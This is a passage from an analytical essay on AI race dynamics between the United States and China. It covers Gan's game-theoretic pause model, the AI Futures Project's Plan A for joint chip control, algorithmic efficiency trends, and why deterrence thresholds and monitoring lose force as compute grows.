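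The months are not forecasts. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values that countries place on survival and control, and the monitoring cost is invented too. Even with the monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting this to 10 per cent would require a monitoring cost of about 5.2, more than three times what a government gains by cooperating. That figure excludes the harm from letting inspectors see military or commercial secrets.

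The game also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, but in Gan's full simulation the leader would restart after 36 months and still finish first, at month 39.6. Losing the lead temporarily matters only if the follower can use the lead while holding it. If the race is as dangerous as in Gan's main scenario, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made racing less deadly. Cooperation then works only until month 10.4.

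The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any particular date. It also doesn't depend on AI research greatly accelerating itself. If the period at full speed lasted 36 months instead of 18, the date would move only from month 18.9 to 19.1. Compute growth matters much more, and governments may be able to control it.

### Could Plan A last long enough?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China control the growth of AI capability. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the six authors, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, want to delay superintelligence to 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action. If governments act, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029,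 pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart it in 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the agreement is meant to work without trust. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for the largest data centres. All these chips go to sites that the other side can audit. Both countries then raise a shared ceiling on capability until the pause.

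By one estimate, the two sides could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's equations give a similar result. A project with a fixed stock of 1.5 per cent of the leader's chips, all used for capability research, would need about 15 years to get from automated engineering to expert-level AI. A racing leader would need 18 months.

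That calculation leaves out improvements in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. If gains like these reached the hidden project and had the same effect as extra chips, the 15 years would shrink to about four and a half, which is shorter than the planned pause.

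Plan A tries to slow the discovery of new algorithms for this reason, and gets most of its progress from more compute. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that the plan leaves researchers free to publish, and that they may find a method efficient enough to run a dangerous AI on modest hardware. Another points out that such a discovery would do more harm in a world that had suppressed algorithms while building huge numbers of chips. A third would instead restrict chips heavily and let algorithms improve, and guesses that this would often gain 15 to 30 years.

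According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a critical review, Plan A lets compute production grow at most fourfold a year. That equals doubling every six months, the rate at which Gan assumes compute grows, so the cap would not slow Gan's clock.

By the time of the pause, the two countries would also be roughly equal in capability. Gan's formula for equal rivals depends on how long a head start must be to prove decisive. If that is 12 months, each country has 12 months to respond at the start of a pause. After five years with chips growing at the same rate, each would have about 16 days. These figures are only indicative, because Gan's model ends at the level where Plan A's pause begins.

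Plan A would make such a breach easier to notice. In Gan's example, the follower cheats with its main programme and may go undetected for months. Under Plan A, it would have to use audited data centres for forbidden training or expel the inspectors, and its rival might know within days. The main danger would then be an open breakout, since a government could still seize the counted chips if it thought it could win before anyone responded.

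The plan rests on other large assumptions. The scenario is written so that American leaders act with unusual foresight. It also assumes that China would agree because it shares many American worries about AI and would prefer an enforced tie to losing. The technology for monitoring data centres would have to be ready in one or two years, and people would have to keep control of expert-level AI inside secure sites long enough to use it for safety research.

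An agreement could shift power even if both sides keep it. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which AI makes the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. After ten years, America would be about nine times larger relative to China than at the start. *Plan A by AI 2040* therefore limits the fastest growth to monitored zones. It expects the caps on compute and robots to be the hardest part to negotiate, because there is no obvious division that both countries would accept. In Fearon's terms, they would be dividing what determines their strength in the next negotiation.

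A permanent ban would avoid some of these arguments, but it would have to last even longer. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* objects that such agreements tend to collapse, after which the race resumes, and that the risk of someone secretly building superintelligence grows with time. Arms control offers some support for the first objection. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an open-ended halt that would last until development can proceed safely. It would limit dangerous research as well as the scale of training. Limiting research addresses the problem of better algorithms more directly than counting chips does.

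### Why threats go out of date

Growth creates a different problem for a state that relies on threats. Fearon observes that a state can't credibly threaten war over a small enough slice of territory, and small steps in AI are hard to deter for the same reason. If each month of progress has a 3 per cent chance of giving a rival a decisive advantage, no single month may seem worth a war, but the chance over two years is 52 per cent.

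A rival that looked ahead might strike early. In Fearon's model, the state making demands prevents this by sizing each demand so that its rival won't fight. An AI company chooses the size of its next model for commercial and technical reasons, and may not know how capable the model is until training ends. It could unintentionally make a gain in capability large enough to provoke an attack.

The rival may also learn about the step too late. Fudenberg and Koh show that the delay between building and releasing a model lets a developer get ahead unseen, and the same delay hides more as progress speeds up. On Gan's full-speed path, a two-month delay conceals about 3 per cent of the total progress to expert-level AI at the beginning and 40 per cent at the end. An intelligence service that was good enough in the first year could miss most of what mattered in the last few months.

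Limits that trigger a response become outdated quickly. Suppose two governments threaten to sabotage any training run above a certain amount of compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, then after three years a run just below the limit could achieve what would have taken about 16 times as much compute when the limit was set. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each time their rivals could dispute whether the old threat still applied.

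A limit based on what AI does may stay useful for longer, but it could be set in the wrong place. Some supporters of deterrence would set it at the point where AI fully automates AI research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that full automation need not cause a self-sustaining acceleration if ideas become harder to find or chips run short. Acceleration could also begin while people still do part of the work. A state that enforced this limit might therefore attack a harmless project or tolerate a dangerous one.

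### What slows the growth of power?

Governments can still monitor the inputs to AI development, such as chips. A hidden laboratory with a fixed stock of chips falls further behind as everyone else's compute grows, so control over new chips becomes more valuable with time. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of tracking AI compute abroad. Such tracking could allow more time to respond even if China never agreed to inspections, although it wouldn't reveal a better algorithm.

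Capability also becomes economic or military power only after people and institutions put it to use. An army must buy a system, test it, train its troops and change its plans. If this takes the leading country 24 months, and a rival nine months behind in capability needs only 12, the rival will have the system in service three months earlier. China's emphasis on spreading the use of AI could therefore offset part of an American lead in frontier capability.

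Slow adoption can also help an agreement. If a country needs longer to turn a secret advance into power, its rival has longer to respond. In Gan's model of equal countries, if a decisive advantage requires a head start of 18 months instead of 12, the last worthwhile month of a pause moves from 12.4 to 22.8. If a six-month head start were enough, a pause would never be worthwhile.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race to AGI could completely dominate the losers. They point out that losing is much less frightening without such domination, because other countries could still resist together and might catch up in time. If governments came to share this view, they would have less reason to race or to attack a leader.

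This brake is probably weakest where governments worry most. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI that gets better at improving algorithms from AI that gets better at a broad range of useful work. The first kind could advance rapidly while the wider economy changed little, which might reassure a government watching factories and employment. But a laboratory can use a new model for AI research as soon as it has trained one, without waiting for customers or soldiers to learn how to use it. Cyberattacks need little adoption either, since a small team with a capable model and enough computers could begin at once.
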